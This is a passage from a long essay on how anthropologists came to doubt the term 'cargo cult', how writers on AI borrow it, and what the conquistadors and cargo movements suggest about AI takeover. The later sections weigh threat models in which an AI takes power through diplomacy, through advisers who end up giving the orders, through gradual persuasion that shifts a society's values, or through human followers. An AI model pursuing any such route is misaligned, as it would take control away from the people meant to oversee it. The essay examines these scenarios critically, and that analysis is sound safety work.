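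Glazier, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, calls Lawrence's study by far the most sophisticated of its kind. In 1988 Lawrence still maintained that religion was the most important part of how people in the area understood the world. His theory explains well why hopes for goods took the form of ritual, but less well why a movement broke out in a particular year or village, because people had believed in ritual knowledge all along.

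### Envy and dignity

Anthropologists disagreed about what drove the movements, and mostly about what cargo meant to the people who wanted it. In 1948 Mair thought the motive was envy of Europeans' much better living conditions. She was defending the movements against colonials who dismissed them as nonsense. If envy was the whole explanation, lessons in hard work and modern manufacturing should cure it, as some officials hoped they would.

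Burridge thought that people around Bogia wanted moral equality and dreamed of becoming new men in a new society. In his view, tinned meat mattered to them because Europeans had it and treated people without it with contempt.

Some evidence from Manus supports Mair. In 1960 followers of a prophet named Sua gave the district commissioner some money and a written order for goods. The order included a million sheets of corrugated steel, 14,000 refrigerators, 16,000 radios, 4,900 sewing machines, 10,000 pigs and five bicycles. Sua's followers put the refrigerators on the list themselves, whereas Lindstrom has argued that Europeans imagined the refrigerators in stories about Tanna. The order also included 4,000 warships, which are hard to explain as a wish for household comforts.

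When people told Schwartz that the cargo stood for a principle, he used to answer, "it's the cargo". He later softened this a little. He and Smith hold that goods were enough for some followers, while others wanted much more. But they think nobody in Manus would have been content without the goods, even if the ancestors had returned.

Mair's and Burridge's explanations are more alike than they seem, because in these societies a man earned respect by having wealth and giving it away, so being poor beside the Europeans also meant having no standing. Paliau, for example, said that losing the contents of his box made him "rubbish". Burridge also gives a reason for the anger, since envy alone would not lead people to say that the missionaries had lied to them.

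### Early nationalism

Paliau's career is the best case for Worsley's view that cargo cults, by uniting old enemies, prepared the way for nationalist politics. The New Way brought rival peoples together, and the movement became a political party. Even the Noise had a political side, since in Tapo's vision all of Manus became one people under Paliau's leadership, with its own courts and officers.

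However, Worsley took his picture of Paliau from Mead's book, which had left out much of the ritual. The Noise also often divided people. Several villages drove off visiting canoes to keep their cargo for themselves. A man named Suluwan gave a more generous reason for the secrecy, saying he feared that God's words might kill people who used them wrongly.

Evidence from movements elsewhere is mixed. Maasina Rule, a post-war movement on Malaita in the Solomon Islands, was strongly nationalist, but Roger Keesing and others argued that it had only minor spiritual elements and was not a cargo cult. John Frum's supporters on Tanna opposed the nationalists. A voter could also find Paliau's council useful without believing Wapei's prophecy about Sunday. Worsley's theory therefore explains what some leaders later made of a movement better than it explains why people joined.

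### Deprivation and illness

David Aberle proposed in 1962 that such movements come from relative deprivation, the gap between what people have and what they think they should have, which Schwartz also saw behind the Vailala Madness. This explains the timing in Manus well. The islanders were no poorer in 1946 than in 1940, but in between they had seen an American base and black men driving its machines, and they had come to expect more.

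The gap is easy to find once a movement has started, so a proper test would measure people's sense of deprivation beforehand and include villages that stayed quiet. Nobody did this. Schwartz and Smith also object that everyone suffers, but only some people expect a miracle to transform the world. They would look instead at the widespread habits of blaming events on someone's intentions and imagining oneself at the center of others' attention. Like the ritual knowledge Lawrence described, these habits may be too common to explain why a movement starts in a particular place.

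In 1973 the psychiatrist B. G. Burton-Bradley traced cargo cults to anxiety or schizophrenia. Wapei may well have been ill, and a diagnosis might explain his beatings and his wish to die, but it can't explain the behavior of his followers. After Tjamilo's brother began to shake at a meeting in Bunai, fifty or more villagers had convulsions. Most were in their late teens or early twenties, though a few were among the oldest in the village. Schizophrenia does not spread through a crowd like this. Schwartz thought that these people, like the shakers at Vailala, were imitating illness. Pita Tapo went back to his government job after he first heard the doctrine, and later fell into a trance and reported a vision of God. The public excitement subsided within three months, and people returned to village life under the New Way.

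### Why one village and not the next

In 1974 Lee Sackett asked why movements appeared in some places and not in others. He proposed that distance from a colonial center was one factor. Very remote communities had too little to do with officials to resent them. Communities near a center had better access to goods and knew more about how the colonial government worked. He expected movements among the people in between, who suffered the government's interference without getting much from it. He also thought that movements needed weak local authority, because an established leader could suppress an upstart prophet.

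The distance rule roughly fits several cases. The Ankave, in their remote valleys, showed little interest in cargo or missions, and Vailala had a government station near enough to trouble it. But no one has defined where the middle distance begins, so the rule can be adjusted to fit the cases. It also does not explain why neighbors such as Orokolo and Arihave reacted so differently to the Vailala Madness. In Manus, Bunai and Pere are about a mile and a half apart on the same shore. Both joined the Noise, but when Tapo came to preach the burning of hats and books, some people in Bunai burned theirs and Pere refused. Several canoes from Pere had set out to hear him but turned around when they met men coming back unimpressed. That chance meeting may have mattered more than the distance to the district office.

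Local authority did not consistently hold back these movements. In the village of Tawi, older men delayed Paliau's program of savings and reform by putting off his young spokesman for months. But when the Noise arrived, older men who had resisted every change joined it and resigned their positions. Ndriol's headman could not stop an unmarried youth from taking over the village. Paliau, who had far more authority than any headman, did not prevent the Noise in 1947 but did end the Cemetery Cult in 1954. Authority may work best against a prophecy when its holder also has a claim to revelation.

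### Counting the movements

Worsley's survey of some sixty movements and Friedrich Steinbauer's 1979 count of 185 don't show how readily people turn to cults when they meet a richer and more powerful society, because nobody has counted the communities that had similar dealings with Europeans and formed no movement. New Guinea alone had thousands of villages. If each of Steinbauer's movements involved one community, nearly one in five communities produced a movement if a thousand had such dealings, but fewer than one in fifty did if ten thousand had them.

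The number of movements is uncertain because scholars disagreed about what to include. The Noise could count as one movement, as part of Paliau's, or as a dozen separate village movements. Robert Maher's study of the Tommy Kabu movement in the Purari delta of Papua mentions cargo cults only on its last page, as something people there might turn to if their hopes of change failed. Some anthropologists suspected that Melanesians had such movements before Europeans came. If so, contact with powerful strangers did not cause all of them, and a fair comparison would need to cover the years before contact too.

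Observers also missed movements. Schwartz and Shargo lived in Bunai to study social change and spoke the language of its meetings, but their neighbors kept the Cemetery Cult secret from them for months. A patrol officer who stopped for a night would have been much less likely to find it. Steinbauer's total therefore leaves out an unknown number of movements.

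## Why anthropologists gave up the term "cargo cult", 1974 to 2026

When Friedrich Steinbauer published his count of 185 Melanesian movements in 1979, anthropologists were already losing confidence in the term "cargo cult" for them. Lindstrom dates the change to the 1970s, when most of the Melanesian colonies became independent. In the same decade the term began to catch on with people who had never read about Melanesia, due in good part to the physicist Richard Feynman.

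### Feynman's runway

In *Cargo Cult Science*, his 1974 commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, Richard Feynman described South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft land with goods during the war and wanted it to happen again. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and had a man sit in a hut as the controller, with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Everything looked right, Feynman said, but "they're missing something essential, because the planes don't land".

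He was criticizing research, especially in education and psychology, that looked like science but lacked its honesty. He wanted scientists to report everything that might make their results invalid. In 1937 a psychologist named Young had tried to teach rats to run to the third door from wherever they started, but they kept going back to the door where the food had last been. Young found that they recognized it by the sound of the floor, and he stopped them by laying the corridor on sand. Later experimenters ignored his work and kept running rats as before.

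This lesson would hold even if no islander had ever built a runway. But Feynman didn't name the islanders, say where they lived or cite a source. His story leaves out the prophets, ancestors, missionaries and colonial officials, and so reduces the cults to a mistake about aircraft.

Feynman put the talk in his best-selling book of 1985, and programmers took up the phrase for code that somebody copies without knowing what it does. Their complaint differs from Feynman's, because copied code often works, while cargo cult science cannot. Lindstrom (2013), in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, found a film critic in Boston, a member of parliament in Botswana and a baseball blogger all using the phrase to criticize something. In 1993 he had thought that using it required at least a desire, a group that shared it and a hopeless method of satisfying it. Twenty years later, critics were using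 it for almost anything they disliked.

### The bamboo airstrips

Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, compared Feynman's description of cargo cults with colonial reports, anthropologists' papers and old magazines. The movements began decades before the Second World War, and their followers expected ships much more often than aircraft. After an extensive search, Shirriff found only a few mock airplanes. One was a cargo house shaped roughly like an aircraft, photographed in 1950. Another was a crude wooden plane in a New Guinea village, mentioned in a 1968 National Geographic book. The third was a small red model that Attenborough filmed on Tanna. Shirriff cites no ethnographic source for the wooden headphones and control towers.

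There is better evidence for the radios. In 1943 a patrol in New Guinea found a bamboo "wireless house" 42 feet across, with a rope aerial strung between two poles and a bamboo cylinder for a receiver. Villagers said it would bring them word of the return of Jesus, who would give them weapons to overthrow white rule. So Feynman was roughly right about the antennas, but these villagers did not build theirs to bring in planes.

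John Frum's followers cleared an airstrip on Tanna in 1943, and other groups in the region built them too. *Time* reported in 1971 that New Guinea cult leaders had hacked strips out of the forest and no planes had come, and in 1972 *National Geographic* mentioned a landing field with an imitation aerial. But in 1966 the Miyanmin, a New Guinea people, cleared an airstrip with hand tools, and a patrol found that aircraft could use it. Baptist missionaries then landed every month with medicine and goods for a store. The Miyanmin had done what Feynman's islanders did, but nobody called it a cargo cult because the planes came.

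Shirriff suspects that the familiar picture comes from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 documentary that ends with villagers beside a bamboo airplane on a mountaintop, lighting torches along a runway at nightfall. The film played in downtown Los Angeles two months before Feynman's talk. Shirriff thinks the scene was staged, because it looks so unlike the anthropologists' reports and because the film-makers paid the villagers generously. He admits he can't prove that Feynman saw it. Feynman could also have picked up the idea from a popular 1974 anthropology book with a very similar scene, or from the two magazine reports, which came out before the talk.

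Many online photographs said to show cargo cults are mislabeled. A widely used picture of a straw airplane comes from a Japanese festival, and a "cargo cult antenna" is a British farmer's straw model of the Jodrell Bank radio telescope. Other popular pictures come from a 1970 film about ancient astronauts. The people it presents as Pacific islanders stand among plants that grow in southern Africa.

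Outsiders missed some movements, but runways are harder to hide than séances, so patrols would probably have reported more runways if they had been common.

### A label for unlike things

McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, wrote that "cargo cults do not exist". She borrowed the argument from Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had said that scholars of totemism took a few customs out of their settings and grouped them together, which made them look stranger than they were. As evidence, she pointed out that observers often disagreed about what they were seeing. Senior officials saw the Tommy Kabu movement in Papua as economic development, while patrol officers saw it as a dangerous cult. On Karavar, an anthropologist described a movement as a cargo cult, while its leaders called it business.

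She thought these activities shared an idea of how change happens. People in Bun, the village in the Sepik region of New Guinea that she wrote about, expected change to be total and sudden, as when a ritual turned a boy into a man, rather than a gradual process in which one thing led to another. When the first villager to leave for school came home and started a youth club, many people thought it might begin a new age. A rumor spread among the women that the club would force them into prostitution. Before independence, families hurried marriages through and people with overdue debts rushed to pay them. Villagers planted each new cash crop with enthusiasm because it might transform their lives, and neglected it when the harvest brought in little money.

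McDowell found the same idea in an earlier study of the Kaliai of New Britain by David and Dorothy Counts. Some Kaliai followed the Story, which taught that snow would fall and that the millennium would have arrived by the time it melted. Others followed the Rule of Money, growing crops for sale and forming companies. An official would have called the first group cultists and the second progressive. But the second group thought a signature on the independence papers would change the whole social order just as suddenly.

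This is good evidence that officials cared more than villagers about the line between cult and business. It doesn't show that the movements had nothing in common, and McDowell's claim is that they had a lot in common with things nobody called cults. Her theory, like Lawrence's theory of ritual knowledge, also doesn't explain timing. If people always expected sudden change, the expectation cannot explain why a movement started in a particular year. One of her own examples suggests a better explanation, that a movement may start after an earlier hope fails. In the Dreikikir area, people planted rice in the 1950s believing it would transform their lives. It failed, and in 1956 a movement with frenzied dancing and attempts to raise the dead spread quickly through the area.

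### Whose desire?

In his 1993 book *Cargo Cult*, Lindstrom asked why outsiders enjoy these stories so much, and answered that they are stories of unrequited love. An islander who watches an empty sea for radios and refrigerators resembles a rejected lover, and also a modern consumer, who keeps buying things and always wants more. Consumers can find reassurance in the story that endless wanting is part of being human. This also explains why the cultist can be a hero as well as a fool. Rock bands have named themselves after cargo cults, and the Burning Man festival in Nevada took the phrase as its theme in 2013.

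Lindstrom's evidence is mostly songs, novels, newspapers and cartoons, and he is persuasive about those. His theory of why people tell cargo cult stories also makes sense of Attenborough's visit to Tanna, where Attenborough brought up the refrigerators and the prophet looked perplexed. But the theory can't establish what Melanesians wanted. Schwartz and Smith reported that Sua's followers in Manus did order 14,000 refrigerators. Schwartz and Smith wrote their book partly because they thought many of their colleagues' ideas about cargo cults "needed firm rebutting".

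### Crossing the word out

Elfriede Hermann objected to what the label did to the people it was applied to. She had studied Yali's movement around Madang, and in 1992 she described the unease of anthropologists who felt that using the term invoked colonial power. The term had once carried that power, since people could be jailed for six months for cargo cult activity. In 2004 she proposed writing "cargo cult" under erasure, with a line through it, as the philosopher Jacques Derrida did with certain words. The line shows that the writer finds the word inadequate but still needs it.

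Hermann argues convincingly that the term does harm. Some writers have described the liberation movements in West Papua, which Indonesia annexed in 1962, as cargoistic, and Lindstrom warns that this makes a serious political struggle look less legitimate. Hermann's case that the concept fits nothing is weaker. Yali's followers, as she describes them, hoped that their ancestors would make money appear in a bottle, which fits the usual definition of a cargo cult fairly well. Kaplan, by contrast, had interpreted the movement she studied, Fiji's Tuka, as a priest's claim to an old authority that the British mistook for a cult.

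### The case for keeping it

Holger Jebens's edited volume *Cargo, Cult, and Culture Critique* (2004) included Hermann's chapter alongside others that argued for keeping the term because it was troublesome. Jebens acknowledged that people had applied it to a confusing mixture of things, but insisted that these things could not exist "in the minds of Western observers alone". In 2009 Ton Otto argued that anthropologists still needed the term to identify a set of cases to compare. He thought these cases arose from a common crisis, in which the exchange systems Melanesians used to judge fairness and a person's worth came under pressure.

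Marc Tabani also wants to keep the term. Like Hermann, he recommends putting it under erasure, but he does so in order to go on using it, whereas she considers the concept inadequate. Marcellin Abong, who edited a 2013 book with Tabani, refused to apply the term to Nagriamel, the Vanuatu movement he was writing about. The book's epilogue, Jolly's *Agreeing to Disagree about Kago*, sides mostly with the critics.

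The defenders are right that the movements had features in common. Worsley listed nine in 1959, among them the return of the dead, the cargo itself, a coming messiah and the exchange of black skin for white. But each movement had a different mix of them, and some lacked even the cargo. Jolly describes Aletta Biersack's study of *mata kamo*, a cult in the New Guinea Highlands whose followers stared at the sun along the shaft of a spear and sacrificed pigs to it. They expected to rise into the sky and live there without work or death. People in the east of the area also hoped for new wealth but those in the west did not, which Biersack connects with how much each group had seen of white people's goods.

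*Mata kamo* supports McDowell because it shows that cargo was not essential even within a single cult. But it also supports Otto, who wants to keep the term for comparison, because Biersack could find this out only by comparing. It seems reasonable to use the label to gather cases and then look at how they differ, but not to count them.

Smith suggests "cargo millenarianism" for people who find "cult" demeaning. He thinks anthropologists went wrong by studying these movements apart from millenarian movements elsewhere. McDowell argued the opposite, that comparing them with millenarian movements elsewhere distracts from what each one meant locally. Both could be partly right, since Smith is mainly asking why human beings are open to such hopes at all, and McDowell why the hopes took the form they did in Bun.

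### After independence

According to Lindstrom, few new movements of the classic kind have appeared since the 1970s, perhaps because local authorities became stronger and villages less isolated. Some of the decline probably reflects the change in vocabulary, since a movement that nobody calls a cargo cult isn't counted as one. In 2000, the prophet Fred's followers on Tanna killed hundreds of pigs and waited for billions of dollars and the resurrection of the dead, much like followers of the movements Worsley described.

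Many of the older movements became churches or political associations. The Lo-Bos Church in Madang descends from Yali's movement. The Tutukuval Isukal Association is still active on New Hanover, where about 2,000 people collected money in 1964 to buy President Lyndon Johnson. They expected him to arrive on the liner *Queen Mary*. They raised $2,000, and took the name Johnson on outboard motors as confirmation that he was sending them cargo. Trying to buy a president does not look like worship, and the anthropologist who studied the episode in depth called it political theater.

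Paliau's church, Wind Nation, sets out its doctrine in a printed booklet that promotes world brotherhood and does not accuse white people of a conspiracy. In 2015 its leaders were planning an octagonal headquarters designed by an architect. Many members were waiting for Paliau's second coming, but the leaders seemed to be postponing it indefinitely. Smith contrasts these building plans with 1947, when Paliau's followers destroyed their canoes.

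Nagriamel began in 1965 as a campaign to recover land from foreign companies on Espiritu Santo, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, and drew perhaps 15,000 followers. Abong, who wants to restore the movement's reputation, says its leader, Jimmy Stevens, had learned from seeing black American soldiers that equality was possible. Stevens made deals with American and French speculators, which brought cash and concrete buildings but undermined the campaign for land. By 1980 the movement had its own coins, flags and passports. That year, troops from Papua New Guinea helped the new state put it down, and Stevens went to prison. His opponents, foreign and local, had called Nagriamel a cargo cult. The label obscures both the dispute about land and what went wrong, since Stevens dealt with the speculators as business partners, not as gods.

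Hopes for wealth from heaven have mostly moved into Christianity. Lindstrom points to "health-and-wealth" churches, which teach that God rewards the faithful in this life, and to bingo and internet money schemes. The change was under way before independence. Around independence, some Abelam in the Sepik region prayed and made donations in the hope that Christ would return with cargo. Similar churches flourish in the United States, where people don't attribute them to the sight of foreigners' aircraft.

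Other groups sell the old movement to visitors, and Lindstrom observes that people on Tanna have learned that tourists will pay for events called "cargo cult". Performers there have good reason to carry the bamboo rifles that tourists come to see, so a parade today is weak evidence about what their grandparents believed.

### What a careful writer can still say

The term is still usable for Melanesian movements in which a prophet promised that the dead, or some other power, would bring wealth and overturn the existing order. Writers who use it should name the movement and the decade, and say what its followers expected and who called it a cargo cult. Contrary to popular accounts, American supply flights did not start the movements, and mock runways were not typical of them.

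The idea that villagers could not reason about cause and effect is also wrong. Worsley recorded that some people had correctly noticed that the local Europeans could not repair their own complicated machines and had to ship them away. They inferred that somebody else must have made the machines, and wrongly concluded that the ships took them back to the ancestors for repair.

Followers also did not generally revere the foreigners who had the goods. In the stories of stolen cargo, the whites were the thieves. After the war, people in the Solomon Islands went to an American army camp, offered $3,000 and asked the soldiers to drive out the British. Margaret Mead's 1963 article on the cults for a newspaper supplement was nevertheless titled "Where Americans are Gods".

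One episode does come close to the popular claim. In 1942 a New Guinea prophet named Tagarab taught that the Japanese soldiers were spirits of the dead, whom Jesus had sent to free the people from European rule. He told his followers to build storehouses for the cargo that the Japanese would bring by air, and to fill them with food for the ancestors. His followers did see armed newcomers as spirits and prepare to welcome them, but they got the idea from Tagarab, who said he received his messages through an iron rod, and the Japanese eventually shot him.

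## How writers on AI have used these cases, 2017 to 2026

Writers on AI have mostly taken the idea of the cargo cult from Feynman, or from the popular picture he passed on, rather than from the anthropologists who were giving up the term. They use it to criticize beliefs about AI that they consider baseless. Cortés appears in a different argument, about whether a small but capable AI could take over the world. The writer who made that argument most fully did not think the Mexica had taken Cortés for a god. More recently, others have asked whether an AI could gather a human following.

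### "Cargo cult" as a criticism

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the expectation of superhuman AI was closer to a religious belief than a scientific one. He described intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities rather than a single scale on which machines could pass us, and noted that a squirrel that remembers where it hid thousands of acorns already beats people at one of them. He doubted that any mind, human or artificial, could be general-purpose, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He thought a machine that thought like a person would have to run on something like brain tissue, and that it would then be cheaper to have a child. Kelly also saw no reason to think that intelligence could grow without limit, or that it could cure cancer by itself, since experiments on living cells take months or years however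 clever the experimenter is. He admitted that he could be wrong, and he supported work on making AI friendly.

Some of Kelly's claims have held up better than others. He wrote that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. He had some reason to complain that nobody could measure this, but AI has since improved much faster than he suggested. He also expected specialized systems to beat general ones, but the same general models now write software, hold conversations and do research mathematics. His point about experiments still holds, because none of that work needs a laboratory.

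In *Cargo Cult AI*, Levine (2023) responded to people who saw early signs of general intelligence in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She argued that these programs find patterns in data but can't reason about why the patterns exist. A network trained on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations could predict where the known planets will appear in the sky, but it wouldn't discover Newton's theory of gravity, which also covers falling apples. Her best example is the mathematician Mark Kac's 1966 question of whether you could work out a drum's shape from its sound. Researchers she interviews for jobs often say you could, with enough recordings. But mathematicians proved in the 1990s, by abstract reasoning, that drums of different shapes can make exactly the same sound. She saw good reason to think that language models would never reason scientifically without new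 kinds of algorithm.

Language models have since done a great deal of abstract mathematics, including proofs that computers have checked step by step, so Levine's forecast looks wrong. She could say that developers have met her condition, because they now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers. But the models are still large neural networks, and reinforcement learning is much older than ChatGPT. Her warning that people will mistake a model's correlations for causes does not depend on the forecast. She describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to associate the disease with a metal token that lay on some patients during the X-ray.

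Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies the phrase "cargo cult" both to chatbots and to the people who use them. A chatbot can tell a teenager it loves him, but in her view it feels no love. She compares users to the islanders because they say "please" in the hope of better answers, adjust the system's "temperature" as if it were a mood, describe its errors as confusion, and in a few cases report talking to a divine being. She extends the comparison to companies that train AI on measurable stand-ins for human values. Just as building a runway does not bring planes, she argues, improving the stand-in does not produce the value.

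Some of her examples don't fit. The temperature setting changes how random a model's choice of words is, so adjusting it isn't a ritual. She also asserts, without argument, that chatbots have no minds, and philosophers disagree about that. Her point about stand-ins is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

The islanders these essays describe don't match the historical record well. Kelly says isolated islanders in Micronesia first met the outside world in the Second World War, took the airmen for gods and prayed to them to drop more goods. But Micronesia had already been under Spanish, German and Japanese rule when the war reached it. The documented movements were mostly farther south, in Melanesia, and their followers usually expected the goods to come from ancestors, not pilots. Levine takes her runways and control towers from Feynman, who gave no source for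 them, though his essay calls for skeptical rigor.

Schmer-Galunder adds the carved headphones to the story and says that the islanders had never seen an aircraft before the war. New Guinea highlanders, however, had met Australians with aircraft in the 1930s. In an earlier, shorter version, *Anthropology for AI* (2025), she noted that scholars had criticized the colonial habit of calling the cults irrational. She left that remark out of the cargo cult section of the later article, though in its introduction she blames early anthropologists for taking customs out of context. The bamboo control towers are a good example of a custom treated this way.

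None of this weakens what the three writers say about AI, because they use the islanders only as an illustration. But a more accurate picture would have helped Schmer-Galunder. Someone who says "please" to a chatbot is treating it as a party to a relationship, which is much closer to how the villagers Lawrence studied dealt with their gods than to the image of a man in wooden headphones.

### Conquest as a precedent for takeover

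In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used Cortés to argue against the assumption that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He added two cases from the same period. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized a chain of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. All three had better technology than their opponents, but in Kokotajlo's view not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. They also knew little about the places they were invading and spent part of their time fighting their own side.

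Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and sailed away, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. Kokotajlo guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese had practice, since they had been taking islands and ports for generations, while the people they met had never dealt with visitors of this kind.

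If he is right, an AI might not need an astonishing new weapon, only somewhat better software, planning and persuasion than its opponents, and human beings could do the fighting. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers turning out in the end to be giving the orders. In a short talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory winning allies for the next battle.

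He mentions the god story only to reject it. His argument works without it, as long as some people have their own reasons to side with a newcomer, as the Tlaxcalans did.

Readers of the post, among them Matthew Barnett, objected that the conquests were mostly due to Old World diseases. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the civil war over the succession. In Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. On this view, the lesson for AI concerns engineered pandemics and has little to do with diplomacy. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that an epidemic that killed nine people in ten would still have left the Spaniards heavily outnumbered. He limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading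 three history books.

He should probably have kept it. The dates in Mexico support him on one point. The Cempoalans and Tlaxcalans joined Cortés in 1519, before smallpox reached the Mexica, so disease doesn't explain the alliances. But smallpox did reach the besieged city, and it helped cause the civil war in Peru. Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war, took ports rather than empires. So none of the three cases shows a tiny force conquering a large state that was free of both epidemic and revolt. When the same objection came up in discussion of the post, Kokotajlo's best reply was that revolts and civil wars are common, so an AI would not have to wait long for one. That is reasonable, but it means the outcome depends at least as much on the condition of the society as on the invader's skill.

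His claim that the technological advantage was small is also doubtful. As evidence, he noted in the talk that many Spaniards gave up their metal armor for Mexica cotton armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. It was almost as good against the arrows and clubs that Spaniards faced, but Townsend found that the crossbow bolts and shot Mexica warriors faced went straight through it. If she is right, the conquest of Mexico is a precedent for a newcomer with a large advantage in some things and none in others. That may be a better description of present AI systems.

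When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He pointed out that there were no other empires of comparable size there for them to fail against. That is true, but it leaves very few cases from which to judge how often such conquests succeed.

The argument about skill credits the Spaniards with some decisions that other people made. A commenter on the talk pointed out that indigenous peoples were already looking for allies against one another, and Townsend's account supports this, since it was the lord of Cempoala who approached Cortés. Kokotajlo wonders why no ambitious local ruler played the Spanish factions against each other and came out on top. In August 1521 the lords of Tlaxcala could have believed they had done something similar, because the foreigners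 had just helped them destroy their worst enemy. The Spanish later gave them a favored status. The Tlaxcalans misjudged how many Spaniards would follow more than they misjudged the ones already there. People who sided with an AI to beat a rival might make a similar mistake, even if they thought it was only a useful machine.

### An AI with human followers

Allies who join for their own reasons can later find reasons to leave, and many of Cortés's allies did leave for a time during the siege. Two forum posts discuss whether an AI could win more lasting support.

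*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, published anonymously, considers an AI that can run only in one large data center. It assumes that the limits people place on AI depend on what their society values, so an AI that gradually changes those values also changes the limits, without having to break a rule. The paper therefore calls on developers to train AI systems to respect a society's right to choose its own values, as well as to follow its present ones.

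The scenario needs a long period in which AI is persuasive but otherwise weak. It also needs one system to be far ahead of its rivals, or another company's AI would overtake it before a slow change in public opinion took effect. The author accepts both conditions. The second does not hold at the end of 2026, when several companies have models of similar strength. One reader thought the danger didn't depend on the AI being misaligned, because a company could use its system in the same way to win public support.

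The AI in this scenario has worshippers, but it also needs ordinary people who have prospered under it and institutions whose income depends on it, because the author expects that a movement of fanatics alone would be easy to discredit. These allies have their own interests, as the Tlaxcalans did, and they actually receive the goods they hope for.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that there is something like an efficient market for power, because people notice a new trick and push back, whereas a hacked computer stays hacked. The author answered that Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler nevertheless gained control of states, and that an AI could help ambitious people do the same, supporting another if one failed. In response to the objection that dictators owe their rise to luck, the author says that most of them wanted power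 unusually badly, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote down their plans years in advance. Presumably, many people who never gained power did the same. The three examples also don't show how often such attempts succeed, and the conquistador cases have the same problem.

The same author raises a good objection from the history of religion. Adults rarely convert, because their existing beliefs are hard to replace, and religions have grown mostly through high birth rates or military conquest. These routes would be slow or closed to an AI. The author answers that a god who replies to prayers would be much easier to believe in, and that some adults have already rearranged their lives around a chatbot.

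The Melanesian record suggests that the objection is right about lasting religions and wrong about sudden movements. The churches on Tanna emptied on a single Sunday in 1941, and in 1947 the Noise spread through villages in Manus within days, though the excitement faded within three months. Those who joined were adults, most of them Christians for years. But they were won over by local people, not foreigners, who promised the return of their own dead or their own customs. An AI trying to found a lasting religion would therefore face a hard task, but one that needed only a few months of fervent support might not, provided that it had prophets whom people already trusted.

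Some readers of the post doubted that AI would soon be good enough at persuasion. One argued that evolution had worked on human persuasion for a very long time and on mathematics hardly at all, so machines would surpass people in mathematics long before persuasion. The gap between the two has turned out to be short, at least for writing. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments by researchers from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, both on policy questions and in changing how much money people might give to charity. The experts matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it.

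This is good evidence for a slight advantage, which is enough to support the post's title. It is weaker evidence about conversion, because changing someone's view of a policy is a much smaller step than changing their religion. Private text exchanges also lack the crowds in which people at Bunai began to shake.

### Authority without worship

If people defer to an AI, their reasons may have little to do with its power. Webb Keane, the anthropologist who wrote *Animals, Robots, Gods*, says in the University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the altar of AI* that people readily see intentions and deep thoughts in anything that uses language, or another system of signs, the way they do. His examples are the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece and the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination. He sees the beginnings of the same habit in people who believe that a music service knows their taste better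 than they do. He noticed that secular engineers and investors who pride themselves on being rational also slip into calling AI god-like.

Keane's comparison with oracles and the I Ching is quite different from the one with Cortés. People could act on an oracle's answers without worshipping the priestess who spoke, just as they can let the I Ching settle a decision without worshipping it. Cortés spoke to his hosts through interpreters, and Cook's officers knew little Hawaiian, so fluency can't explain how people received either man. Of the figures in the earlier cases, John Frum best fits Keane's account, because he was supposed to speak every language and talked with men over their kava.

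Keane's examples come from an interview, not a test, and show only that the habit is old and widespread. They don't show how strong it is, or when people stop trusting an oracle that has misled them. His practical warning is easier to check. He says large companies make these systems and have interests of their own, so people who grant authority to an AI may be granting it to a corporation without noticing.

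Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, consider people who would deliberately give an AI authority. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so humanity could lose control by ceasing to choose its own goals, even if no AI seized it. Their examples include the AI "successionists", who are open to digital beings replacing humanity, although some oppose any human suffering along the way, and Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI. They concede that some of these ideologies may not have lasted, but say a later one could persuade many people to leave the choice of goals to machines. They do not estimate how likely that is.

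Chin and colleagues advise going slowly. They argue that humanity has usually changed its religious goals over generations, and often because the new ones made life better. Christianity spread in Rome during a plague in the third century, when Christians nursed the sick and pagans abandoned them. The Noise is a counterexample, since it took hold within days and left villagers without the canoes they fished from. The advice may still be good, but the history is weaker evidence than Chin and colleagues suggest that people will follow it.

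A religion such as Way of the Future by definition treats AI as a god. A successionist can think that a machine would make better decisions than people, or deserves to inherit the earth, without worshipping it. The conquest Kokotajlo describes does not require any reverence. Reverence would matter most in the scenario of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, if an AI that could not yet compel anyone asked its supporters to bear a heavy loss for its sake. Allies with interests of their own would probably refuse. The villagers near Vailala who destroyed their sacred objects did accept such a loss, but the people who told them to do it were their neighbors.

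## Devotion to chatbots in 2025 and 2026 compared with the historical cases

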